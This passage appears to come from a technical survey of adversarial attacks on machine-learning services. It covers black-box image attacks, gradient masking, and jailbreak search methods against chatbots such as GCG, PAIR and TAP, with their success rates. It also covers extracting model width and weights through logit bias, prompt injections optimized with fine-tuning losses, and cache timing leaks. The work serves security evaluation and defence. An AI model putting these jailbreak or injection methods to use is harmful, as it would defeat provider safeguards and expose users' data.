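The squares get smaller as the search continues, and the attack stops when the true label no longer has the highest score. Each round uses one query. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the same perturbation budget of about 13. Against the ResNet-50 classifier, it succeeded on every photograph that the classifier had originally classified correctly, with a mean of 73 queries and a median of 11. Against another network, the median was 1, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful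 attacks.

Much of this efficiency comes from the shape of the changes. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changed pixels at random instead of grouping them in squares, the mean number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339. They argue that squares work better because the first layer of such a network applies small square filters across the image, and a square change completely fills more of these filters than any other shape of the same area.

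Finite differences fail when small changes to the image don't produce measurable changes in the scores. If a service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, two nearly identical images often get the same score, and the estimated slope is zero. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, also point out that randomness inside the model severely disrupts these estimates, and that some training methods leave the scores almost flat around each image. The Square Attack works better in flat regions because it makes large changes, but it still needs scores to determine whether a failed attempt came closer to succeeding.

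### Final decisions

When the service returns only a label, a slightly altered photograph of a cat almost always still comes back as "cat", so the attacker can't tell which changes help. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack therefore starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and works back towards the cat photograph. The starting image is random noise or, if the attacker wants the label "truck", any image that the classifier calls a truck. At each step, the attack moves a short distance in a random direction that keeps it equally far from the cat photograph, then checks the label. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the cat photograph and checks again. It undoes any step that restores the label "cat".

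The image therefore moves along the decision boundary and looks more and more like the original photograph. The attack adjusts its sideways steps so that about half of them keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long to treat the boundary as flat, so the attack shortens them. The attack makes the perturbation as small as it can rather than working within a fixed budget, and the evaluator then checks whether the result falls within the budget.

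Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's labels, with two gradient-based attacks. On all three ImageNet classifiers they tested, its median change to the image was smaller than that of the widely used Carlini–Wagner attack on default settings, but larger than DeepFool's. An attacker who sees only labels can thus find adversarial examples about as close to the original as those found with full access, but only after many queries.

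The Boundary Attack wastes many of its queries because it learns little from the steps it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejected steps as well. At a point $x_t$ on the boundary, the attacker tries $B$ small random changes $u_b$ and computes

$$\hat{v}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where $\phi$ is +1 if the changed image gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the right one, and $\delta$ sets the size of the changes. Adding the changes that produced "truck" and subtracting those that produced "cat" gives an arrow pointing away from the boundary, into the region of wrong labels. The attacker moves the image along this arrow. They then search the straight line back to the original photograph for the place where the label switches. Each query halves the stretch of line left to search, so ten queries locate the boundary to within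 a thousandth of the line's length. The new point is usually closer to the original than the old one, and the process starts again from there.

Chen and colleagues prove that the arrow's average direction approaches the true gradient's as $\delta$ approaches zero, provided the starting point lies exactly on the boundary. The search along the line is therefore essential, because it supplies the next starting point. They report that the method needs significantly fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, also describes it as stronger than the Boundary Attack against defended classifiers of handwritten digits when both get the same number of queries.

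Label-only attacks have trouble with randomized classifiers. Near the boundary, such a classifier may label the same image "cat" once and "truck" the next time, and a wrong label early in the search along the line misdirects the rest of the search. Mahmood and colleagues cite earlier claims that these attacks may do poorly on randomized models. They also cite evidence that adding a little random noise to each input may be enough to stop query-based attacks.

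Ilyas and colleagues (2018) measured how much harder an attack becomes as the service returns less information, testing one ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, at three levels of feedback. When they could see only the top label and its score, they started from an image of the target class so that its score was visible. They then alternated between blending in the original photograph and raising the target class's score. When they could see only the label, they sent many noisy copies of each image and used the share that kept the target label as a substitute for the score. The table also includes the Square Attack's result on the same type of classifier with the same budget, but that attack only had to produce some wrong label, which is much easier than producing a chosen one. Success rates are shares of attacked images.

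| What the attacker sees | Attack | Goal | Success rate | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for every label | NES | A chosen wrong label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | NES, starting from the chosen label | A chosen wrong label | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | NES, using noisy copies | A chosen wrong label | 90% | 2.7 million |
| Score for every label | Square Attack | Any wrong label | 99.7% | 24 |

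Hiding the scores made this attack require more than 200 times as many queries. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one commercial service, after 2,500 free ones. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 per image with all the scores and about $6,500 with labels alone. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image service then allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, the attack would take about 6 minutes with all the scores and 25 hours with labels alone. They add that a service might notice someone sending thousands of nearly identical images. The ratio depends on the method, and later label-only attacks such as HopSkipJumpAttack narrowed the gap.

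### Transfer without queries

An attacker who can't query the target while making the image runs PGD on a surrogate instead. Because they have the surrogate's weights, they again get all 3,072 slopes from one backward pass. They then submit the finished image to the target.

The method works because networks trained for the same task tend to fail on many of the same images, though a given pair may not. Brendel and colleagues cite work in which adversarial examples computed on several surrogates at once fooled the target up to 100% of the time in some settings. They also cite a defence, training the target on adversarial examples from other models, that did very well against nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition. Ilyas and colleagues note that transfer is especially unreliable when the attacker wants the target to give a particular label. Two classifiers may both mislabel an altered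 cat photograph but give it different labels.

Attackers who can make some queries can use them to improve the surrogate. Mahmood and colleagues describe an attacker who replaces the training images' original labels with the target's predictions and trains the surrogate on the new labels. The surrogate then learns to reproduce the target's mistakes, including any caused by a defence. The attacker makes these queries once and can then attack any number of images, whereas the Square Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack need new queries for each image.

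### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model has no useful gradients for an attacker to follow, even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. It is like measuring the slope on a staircase, where each step is flat although the stairs lead upwards. PGD therefore fails on such a model, and an evaluator may mistake this failure for robustness.

Athalye and colleagues took their nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose those that claimed white-box robustness, leaving out two that came with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They reimplemented each defence and kept to the perturbation budget and threat model in its paper, so that its developers couldn't object that the attack was unfair. In seven of the nine, the design of the defence itself made gradients useless to the attacker, an effect Athalye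 and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

The defences hid their gradients in three ways, and each called for a different attack.

Some defenses interrupted the gradient calculation with an operation that has no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values or compressing the image as a JPEG. Athalye and colleagues ran the real operation on the forward pass and used a smooth approximation of it on the backward pass. If an operation only cleans up an image, its output is nearly the same as its input, so the backward pass can skip it.

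Other defences added randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws. The resizing defence's developers had called an attack on a large set of random choices "computationally impossible". Averaging reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, compared with the 32.8% the developers had reported under their own strongest attack.

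The remaining defences passed the image through a long series of network computations before classifying it. Gradients multiplied through so many stages tend to shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. The attacker can avoid this problem by searching only among images that the series would leave unchanged, or by using a smooth approximation of the series on the backward pass.

| Defence | How it hid the gradient | Accuracy under the new attack |
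|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixel values, used alone | Operation without a usable slope | 0% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression | Operation without a usable slope | 0% |
| Detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality | Operation without a usable slope | 5% |
| Random removal of neurons | Randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long series of computations | 9% |
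| Defense-GAN | Long series of computations | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Did not hide it | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Did not hide it | 15% |

The defences were tested on different image datasets and with different budgets, so the rows don't rank them. The budget for cascade adversarial training, for instance, was half the one for adversarial training. The attack on Defense-GAN was a partial success, working on only 45% of images. Athalye and colleagues argue that the defence's principle fails completely and that flaws in its implementation happened to hinder their attack. The thermometer figure is for the encoding alone. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding kept 30% accuracy, which is lower than adversarial training achieved without it.

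The paper that introduced thermometer encoding had reported evidence of the problem. The classifier kept 80% accuracy under the paper's white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model. A white-box attacker can use transferred examples too, so the 80% figure overstated white-box robustness, as in the case that Tramèr and colleagues found. The same holds when a query-based attack lowers accuracy more than the white-box attack, because someone with the weights can run it on a private copy of the target.

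Andriushchenko and colleagues found a larger reversal in an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier had been trained against one kind of small change, and they tested it against another, which limits the total size of the change but not the change to each pixel. A single run of PGD lowered accuracy to 79.6%, and 100 runs from random starting points lowered it to 59.8%. One run of the Square Attack, with 10,000 queries per image and no access to the weights, lowered it to 16.7%. On another digit classifier, defended by a method called clean logit pairing, one run of PGD lowered accuracy to 62.4% and 10,000 runs lowered it to 4.1%. A single run of the Square Attack, which uses random search, lowered it to 6.1%, nearly as low as the 10,000 runs of PGD.

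A small reversal may only mean that earlier attacks didn't search hard enough. On a digit classifier trained with a method called TRADES, the Square Attack lowered the best known accuracy under attack from 93.33% to 92.58%, which is weak evidence of masking. A black-box attack's failure to beat PGD is also weak evidence that there is no masking. On the classifier that the Square Attack reduced to 16.7% accuracy, another black-box attack, SignHunter, left accuracy at 95.9% because it searched only a restricted set of changes suited to a different kind of budget. An evaluator who checked PGD against SignHunter alone would have found no sign of masking.

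Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs: a one-step attack beats a repeated one, random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, or a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful. Accuracy that stays above zero with no limit on the change is also a warning sign, since the attacker could replace the cat with a picture of a truck. They caution that these tests may not catch every case.

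### Language models

PGD doesn't carry over directly to a chatbot, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace one whole token with another. The gradient describes how the loss responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a token inside the model, so it may not accurately predict the loss after the token is replaced.

Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. The attacker adds a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens to a request that the chatbot would refuse. The loss measures how unlikely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing. Each step of the search has four parts:

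1. A backward pass estimates, for each of the 20 positions, how much every possible replacement token would change the loss.
2. The attacker keeps the most promising replacements for each position.
3. They form 512 candidate suffixes, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the shortlist.
4. They run the model on all 512 and keep the suffix with the lowest loss.

PGD on a photograph doesn't need to test candidates because the gradient is reliable over a small step. GCG does, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that it usually runs for 500 steps, which takes 256,000 evaluations of the model for one short suffix. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single-token replacements, and each step of GCG tests fewer than one in a thousand of them. The shortlist makes the search feasible, but Nasr and colleagues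 still consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. They generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

An attacker who sees token probabilities can run a random search on text, much like the Square Attack. They change a few tokens of the suffix and keep the change if it makes the model more likely to open its reply agreeably. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls access to token probabilities grey-box, though the labels vary here too. The same paper classes the AutoDAN attack as white-box, while *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a comparison of black-box attacks.

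If the service returns only text, a second language model can guide the search. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge model scores the reply. The attacker model then uses the exchange to revise the prompt. TAP extends this to a branching search that follows several lines of attack and drops the weak ones. Both methods try far fewer prompts than GCG, because the attacker model can write the kinds of wording that tend to work on chatbots instead of searching through arbitrary tokens.

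He et al. gave 11 attacks the same limit of 100 queries to the target for each of 200 harmful requests. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, PAIR succeeded on 78.5% of the requests and TAP on 85%. PAIR averaged 29.2 queries per request and TAP averaged 27.5, counting each failure as 100. Against one of OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models, PAIR succeeded on only 30.5% of the requests and TAP on 22.5%. The same scorer judged every attack, so scoring errors are less likely to explain these differences than to explain differences between papers.

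More elaborate attacks didn't always succeed more often. Best-of-N randomly alters the request until something works. Against a small Llama 3.1 model, it succeeded on 43.5% of requests after 5 queries, compared with 60.5% for TAP, but after 100 queries it was ahead by 96% to 91.5%. Query counts can also understate the attacker's work. ReNeLLM succeeded on 98.7% of requests, averaged over five targets, with 3.9 queries per request, by having the attacker model rewrite a prompt repeatedly before sending it. A service that counts only the queries it receives would miss almost all of that rewriting.

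Few recent results compare levels of access on the same target. Nasr and colleagues made this comparison on RPO, a defence that adds an optimized prompt to block harmful requests. Their gradient-based attack succeeded on 96% of the harmful test requests. A reinforcement-learning attack, in which a second language model proposes prompts and learns from the target's responses, succeeded on 98%. The two-point difference is too small to rank the methods, but it suggests that the gradient gave the attacker little or no advantage there. Comparisons between open and closed models don't isolate the effect of access. *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) reports average success rates of 26.5% on closed models and 36.8% on open ones, but it used the same black-box attacks on both, so the gap comes from the models, not the attackers' access.

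As with gradient masking, a failed gradient-based attack can make a chatbot look more robust than it is, even if the defence hides nothing. GCG can fail because text is discrete, so someone who has the chatbot's weights and runs only GCG may rate it as more robust than an evaluator who sends it persuasive prompts would.

Attackers can also compute a jailbreak on an open model and try it on a closed one. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) builds prompt injections this way, using a surrogate model and no information from the target. Such attacks transfer much better to some targets than to others. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested a white-box attack called DSN on several closed models. On a single try, it succeeded 88% of the time on GPT-3.5, 11% on GPT-4o and 1.67% on Claude Sonnet 4. The low figure for Claude Sonnet 4 is stronger evidence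 about DSN than about the model's general robustness. Another attack in the same group succeeded 11.93% of the time on a single try and 44% with its full number of queries.

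## What a model's own query interface gives away

An attacker who can query a model can use its answers to find inputs that make it fail and to work out parts of the model itself. Recovering a model's weights, architecture or behaviour without authorised access to them is called model extraction. The attacker reads only what the provider chose to return, so nothing has leaked in the strict sense. But with enough answers, the attacker can learn things that only a white-box attacker is supposed to know under the threat model.

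### Solving for the weights of a small model

A logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers that companies use. It multiplies each of $d$ input values by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and turns the total into a probability $p$. Rearranging the formula gives a linear equation:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+\beta$$

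The attacker chooses the input $x$ and the service returns $p$, so the only unknowns are the $d$ weights in $w$ and the bias $\beta$. Each query gives one equation, so finding them all takes $d+1$ queries, provided that none of the equations follows from the others.

An attacker can recover a logistic regression model with two inputs in three queries. Suppose the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return the probabilities 0.2689, 0.7311 and 0.3775. Their log-odds are −1, 1 and −0.5. The first value is the bias, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and 0.5. The attacker can then compute the model's gradients exactly.

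In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained logistic regressions on several datasets and recovered them with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tested. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, each copy would have cost less than ten cents. On Amazon's service, they used 650 queries to copy a model that recognizes handwritten digits, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts. The number of queries depends on the number of weights, not on the amount of training data, so copying a model can cost far less than training it.

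Queries to a neural network give the attacker nonlinear equations in its parameters, but the attacker can still train a copy until it reproduces the probabilities that the service returned. Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to copy a small network with 2,225 parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of tested inputs.

A copy can also reduce the number of queries that other attacks need. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognizable faces from a face classifier's training data, using about 20,600 queries per face, or around 800,000 for all 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to extract a close copy of the classifier, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy with no further queries. An evaluator who allowed 50,000 queries but tried only the direct method would have concluded that an attacker could recover just two faces.

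### How logits reveal a language model's width

A large language model has far too many weights, and too many non-linear steps, for anyone to solve for all of them like this. Its last step is linear, however. The model condenses the text so far into a list of $m$ numbers, the hidden vector $h$. It then multiplies this vector by an output matrix $W$, which has one row per token, to get the logits:

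$$z=Wh$$

The number $m$ is the model's hidden dimension, or width. A typical model has a width of a few thousand and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so its logits can't vary independently.

The table below shows a toy model with five tokens and a width of two. The attacker sees only the three columns of logits, not the rows of $W$ or the hidden vectors.

| Token | Row of $W$ (secret) | Prompt 1, $h=(1,2)$ | Prompt 2, $h=(3,1)$ | Prompt 3, $h=(-1,3)$ |
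|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| E | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 7 |

The logits for prompt 3 are twice those for prompt 1 minus those for prompt 2. The attacker can find the multipliers 2 and −1 from tokens A and B alone, and these multipliers correctly predict the logits for C, D and E. The same method works for a fourth or fifth prompt. If the width were three, the predictions would almost certainly fail, so the attacker concludes that the width is two.

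For a real model, the attacker places the logits from $n$ prompts side by side in a matrix $Q$. Since $Q=WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the $m$-dimensional hidden vectors, the rank of $Q$ (the number of linearly independent columns) is at most $m$. It equals $m$ if $W$ and $H$ both have rank $m$, which is very likely once the attacker has sent enough different prompts. The attacker therefore keeps sending prompts until the rank stops growing.

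Computers round the logits, so in practice no column is an exact combination of the others. The attacker measures how much the columns vary in each of a set of independent directions and estimates the model's width from where the variation drops sharply. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on six open models, and the estimate was within one of the true width for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but was measured at 757. They found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

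The same logits reveal the output matrix $W$, but only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix. In the toy example, the columns for prompts 1 and 2 together equal $W$ times a 2-by-2 matrix that the attacker doesn't know. Replacing $W$ by $WG$ and every hidden vector $h$ by $G^{-1}h$, for any invertible matrix $G$, would leave the logits unchanged. Carlini and colleagues prove that for transformers with residual connections, which are standard, logits alone can't determine $W$ exactly.

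### What researchers recovered from commercial models

Commercial services don't return every logit. In early 2024, OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also had a logit bias setting that let users add up to 100 to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to make the model use certain words.

Together these two features expose the rest of the logits. The log-probability $y_i$ of a token is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to four tokens, which puts them in the top five along with the token $R$ that would otherwise have come first. Subtracting removes the constant:

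$$z_i-z_R=y_i-y_R-B$$

Each query gives four logits relative to $R$, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. The attacker never learns $R$'s own logit, but the relative logits are enough to find the width and to run any attack that needs a score for every token. A threat model that grants "the top five log-probabilities" but omits logit bias therefore understates what the attacker can read.

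Carlini and colleagues used this method on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

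OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the last two. Carlini and colleagues also recovered the output matrix for ada and babbage. After they corrected for the unknown scrambling, its typical error was below 0.001, compared with about 0.02 for random weights on the open models. The paper says in one place that this attack worked on all five models, but its results table marks it as not implemented on the other three, to keep their weights secure.

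The rest of each model remained secret. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer, because the earlier layers are non-linear. They also see no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. An attacker needs every layer to compute gradients, so stealing one layer doesn't give a black-box attacker white-box access.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed a width of 4,096, reasoning that developers usually choose powers of two and that faulty outputs could have inflated the reading. They estimated that the model uses about 7 billion parameters for each token, since most models of that width do. The reading is good evidence that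 the width is no more than about 4,650. The guess of 4,096 is weaker, because OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which isn't a power of two.

Finlayson and colleagues also show how to reuse the collected outputs. In the toy example, two logits were enough to fill in the other three. They estimate that an attacker with a full set of outputs from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo can likewise recover the full output for each new prompt with about 800 queries instead of 25,000. The set also identifies the model, because two models almost never produce outputs confined to the same combinations. Outsiders can therefore detect when a provider retrains or replaces a model without announcing it. Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should keep the feature because this helps evaluators, whose results hold only for the version they tested.

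After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's interface as still offering logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. An attacker can use binary search to find the smallest bias that makes another token the most likely, which reveals the gap between the two tokens' logits. The paper's attacker uses these values to reconstruct a hidden prompt, such as a company's system prompt. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) reports that services typically return at most 20 output probabilities.

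### Using training losses as a score

A developer who fine-tunes a hosted model uploads prompts paired with the replies they want. At each training step, the service reports a loss, which is higher when the model gives those replies less probability. Developers need these losses to see whether the training is working. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used them to guide a search for prompt injections against Google's Gemini models.

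One attack depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. If the customer sets it close to zero, the weights hardly change, so the reported loss is effectively the original model's. An attacker can therefore pair a candidate injection with the reply they want and use the loss to measure how close the model is to giving that reply.

Google didn't document how it calculated the loss, so Labunets and colleagues compared it with average log-probabilities from another Google service. The two agreed almost perfectly for long replies. For short replies the loss was noisier, but the lowest-loss candidate was still usually among the best few of ten.

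The researchers took 40 handwritten indirect injections from the public PurpleLlama benchmark and put 20 adjustable tokens before and after each one. Each round of the search used two fine-tuning jobs with 1,000 candidates each, one to choose the position to change and the other to choose the new token. The service shuffled the candidates, but always in the same way for a given number of candidates, so the researchers could work out approximately which loss belonged to which one. After 45 rounds, or 90 jobs, they kept the version that had worked best.

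To find out how much the losses helped, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses. The success rates below are averages over the 40 injections, with about 20 replies scored for each. A reply counted as a success only if it followed the injected instruction without mentioning it.

| Attack | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections | 42.5% | 27.5% |
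| Search guided by random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Search guided by training losses | 82.0% | 65.3% |

The losses account for about 21 percentage points of the improvement on each model. Almost as much came without them, probably in part because both searches kept the best of many attempts, while the original injections were not selected this way. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, injections optimized against 1.5 Flash succeeded 89% of the time and those from the random search 85.5%, so the losses made little difference there.

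Google had earlier reported success rates of 0% to 9% for an automated attack on Gemini 1.5 that used 15 million queries and internal access. The attack was designed to find a single text that would make the model disclose sensitive information in many situations, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they do show how much a low success rate can depend on which attack the evaluator chose.

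Each injection took about 15 hours to optimize against 1.0 Pro and 60 hours against 1.5 Flash. Google charged nothing for fine-tuning at the time, so the researchers paid only for the replies they scored, and the whole set of attacks cost less than $10.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the attack in November 2024. In April 2025 Google raised the minimum learning rate, which rules out jobs that leave the model almost unchanged. It also set a minimum batch of four examples, so that a reported loss no longer corresponds to a single candidate. OpenAI had started enforcing a higher minimum learning rate around January 2025, for reasons the researchers didn't know. Google's separate Vertex AI service had accepted extremely low learning rates, and the researchers couldn't check whether it still did.

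Limiting the use of small learning rates is probably not a general solution, because honest developers also need them, especially for stable training. A threat model for a chatbot that customers can fine-tune should list the training losses among its outputs, even if the chatbot returns only text.

### Rounding the scores

Rounding can defeat finite-difference attacks, but it is much less effective against equation solving. If the two-input model above rounded its probabilities to 0.27, 0.73 and 0.38, the attacker would calculate weights of 1.99 and 0.51 and a bias of −0.99, all within about 0.01 of the true values. The attacker could reduce the error further with more queries.

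The most extreme form of rounding is to return only the label. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on their logistic regressions, using an older method that searches for points on the decision boundary. It needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with probabilities. Another method trained a copy on labels near the boundary, and the copy matched the original on over 99% of inputs after 827 queries. Hiding the probabilities raised the cost of copying these models from cents to perhaps a dollar at Google's price. Honest users would lose more than attackers, since a bank, for example, can't rank loan applicants by risk using only labels.

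Language models are harder to protect or attack in this way because the rank method needs precise logits. Carlini and colleagues expect that adding enough random noise to the logits would stop the method, but the noise could also make the model less useful.

Rounding can even reveal information that exact arithmetic would hide. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so in theory no query can reveal the constant. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows how to recover it using only the model's choice of token. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28, and the attacker adds a bias of 2 to the first and very slightly more than 4 to the second. The totals are 32 and very slightly more than 32, which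 the computer rounds to a tie. If both logits had been 0.125 lower, the totals would lie just below 32, where the gaps are smaller, so the second token's lead would survive the rounding and the model would choose a different token.

Chen and Gong need at most 52 queries to recover the original logits of two tokens, under stated assumptions that include the service always picking the highest-scoring token and computing the same logits each time. An extended version worked on all 128 test inputs in each of three widely used programs for running language models. The rounding that leaks the logits is a side channel, since nobody meant it to carry information. An attacker who already has the relative logits gains only one more number per prompt. The fix is to subtract the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias, which affects users little because they can still steer the choice of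 tokens.

### Returning fewer scores

A service that returns only 20 of 100,000 log-probabilities can still reveal where most of the probability lies. If the 20 returned tokens have probabilities that add up to 0.98, the remaining tokens share only 0.02. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) proves that, when a service returns properly normalized probabilities, the uncertainty about the full distribution shrinks to the share held by the hidden tokens. The paper treats copying a model's skills as a separate question, because a copy that matches the probabilities more closely isn't always more capable.

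The few scores that remain can also leak information about an input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the top 20 logits to predict attributes the user hadn't asked about. The classifiers did better than chance, in some cases with as few as 100 examples.

As long as the service offers logit bias, the attacker can bring any token into view. Carlini and colleagues measured how the cost of recovering a logit rises as the service returns less:

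| What the service returns | Queries per logit | Precision in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| One log-probability, with the bias limited to −1 or 0 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Only the chosen token, best method | 3.7 | 18.0 |
| Only the chosen token, simple search | 10.0 | 7.2 |

If a provider removes log-probabilities altogether, the best attack needs about 15 times as many queries, which would discourage some attackers but not a well-funded competitor. Removing logit bias is more effective. In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, although Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings, such as temperature, might leak logits too. Developers use logit bias to force outputs into a required format or to block particular words. Replacing it with a block-list would preserve some of these uses and still stop the attack. A provider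 could also prevent customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query.

A provider can instead disguise the model's width. Carlini and colleagues added dimensions filled with random noise to GPT-2 Small so that the attack would measure its width as 1,024 rather than 768. This defense protects little besides the width.

None of these restrictions stops an attacker from training a copy on the model's text, which the provider can't withhold because customers pay for it. The attacker can then use the copy as a surrogate for transfer attacks. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies this imitation as model extraction, along with parameter recovery.

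### Limiting and monitoring queries

A query limit works best against attacks that need many queries. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo took up to 40 million queries, but copying a logistic regression took 41, which no usable limit would prevent. Carlini and colleagues consider limiting the number of logit-bias queries for each prompt, since the width-finding attack needs at least as many logits per prompt as the model's width. The provider would have to choose the limit without regard to the true width, or the limit would reveal it. It would also have to pool the queries of all its customers, because an attacker can open many accounts, and keeping that record puts honest users' privacy at risk. Once one attacker has collected a full set of outputs, anyone with a copy can use the cheaper method of Finlayson and colleagues.

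Monitoring leaves the interface unchanged for honest users. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that individual extraction queries often look plausible, so the provider has to look for a pattern across a window of traffic. Long attacks from one account are therefore easier to detect than short attacks or attacks spread across many accounts. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers have often evaded earlier detectors of this kind.

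The settings of a query can reveal more than its text. Labunets and colleagues requested a learning rate of $10^{-45}$ for their fine-tuning jobs, which is plainly too small to train anything, yet they describe the jobs as indistinguishable from honest ones. A provider could have flagged those jobs without reading any prompts. An attacker who knew about such a check would pick a less conspicuous learning rate, so an evaluator has to test the monitoring with adaptive attacks, as with any other defence.

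## Timing leaks from caches in language-model servers

So far the attacker has used only the output that the service returns. An attacker can also measure how long a chatbot takes to start replying. If the server reuses computation between customers, that time can reveal what other people have typed.

### How a shared cache reveals a match

A language-model server runs the whole prompt through the model, then generates the reply one token at a time. For each token in the prompt, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which the model needs whenever it processes a later token. The server stores them in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them.

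A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same tokens have identical keys and values up to the first difference. With prefix caching, the server keeps these keys and values after replying and reuses them for the next prompt that starts the same way. If one customer asks for a contract "in French" and the next asks for the same contract "in German", the server can reuse the keys and values for everything before "French", but it could reuse none of them if the prompts' first words differed.

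A match (a cache hit) shortens the time to the first token of the reply. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured this on a real server running a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor (GPU). With a shared beginning of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds on a miss and 32.8 on a hit. The paper's figures of 50 and 5 milliseconds come from its simulations.

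Suppose a clinic's prompts start with a patient's name, followed by about 2,100 tokens of standard instructions that the attacker knows. The attacker sends the same text with different names and times the first token of each response. With "Alice", the cache match ends at the name and the first token takes about 150 milliseconds. With "Maria", it takes about 33 milliseconds, so somebody has recently sent a prompt about Maria.

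The signal is much weaker when the unknown text comes last. If the saving in Addagada's measurement is spread evenly across tokens, each extra matching token saves about 0.055 milliseconds, which network delays can easily hide. The attacker also cannot simply repeat a guess and average the times, because a wrong guess enters the cache too, and repeated attempts will match that entry until the server discards it.

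An attacker who can detect such small differences can extend a known prefix. Starting from "Write to my", they try "manager", "landlord" and other likely words, keep the one that matches, and continue from there. A language model on the attacker's own computer can supply the guesses.

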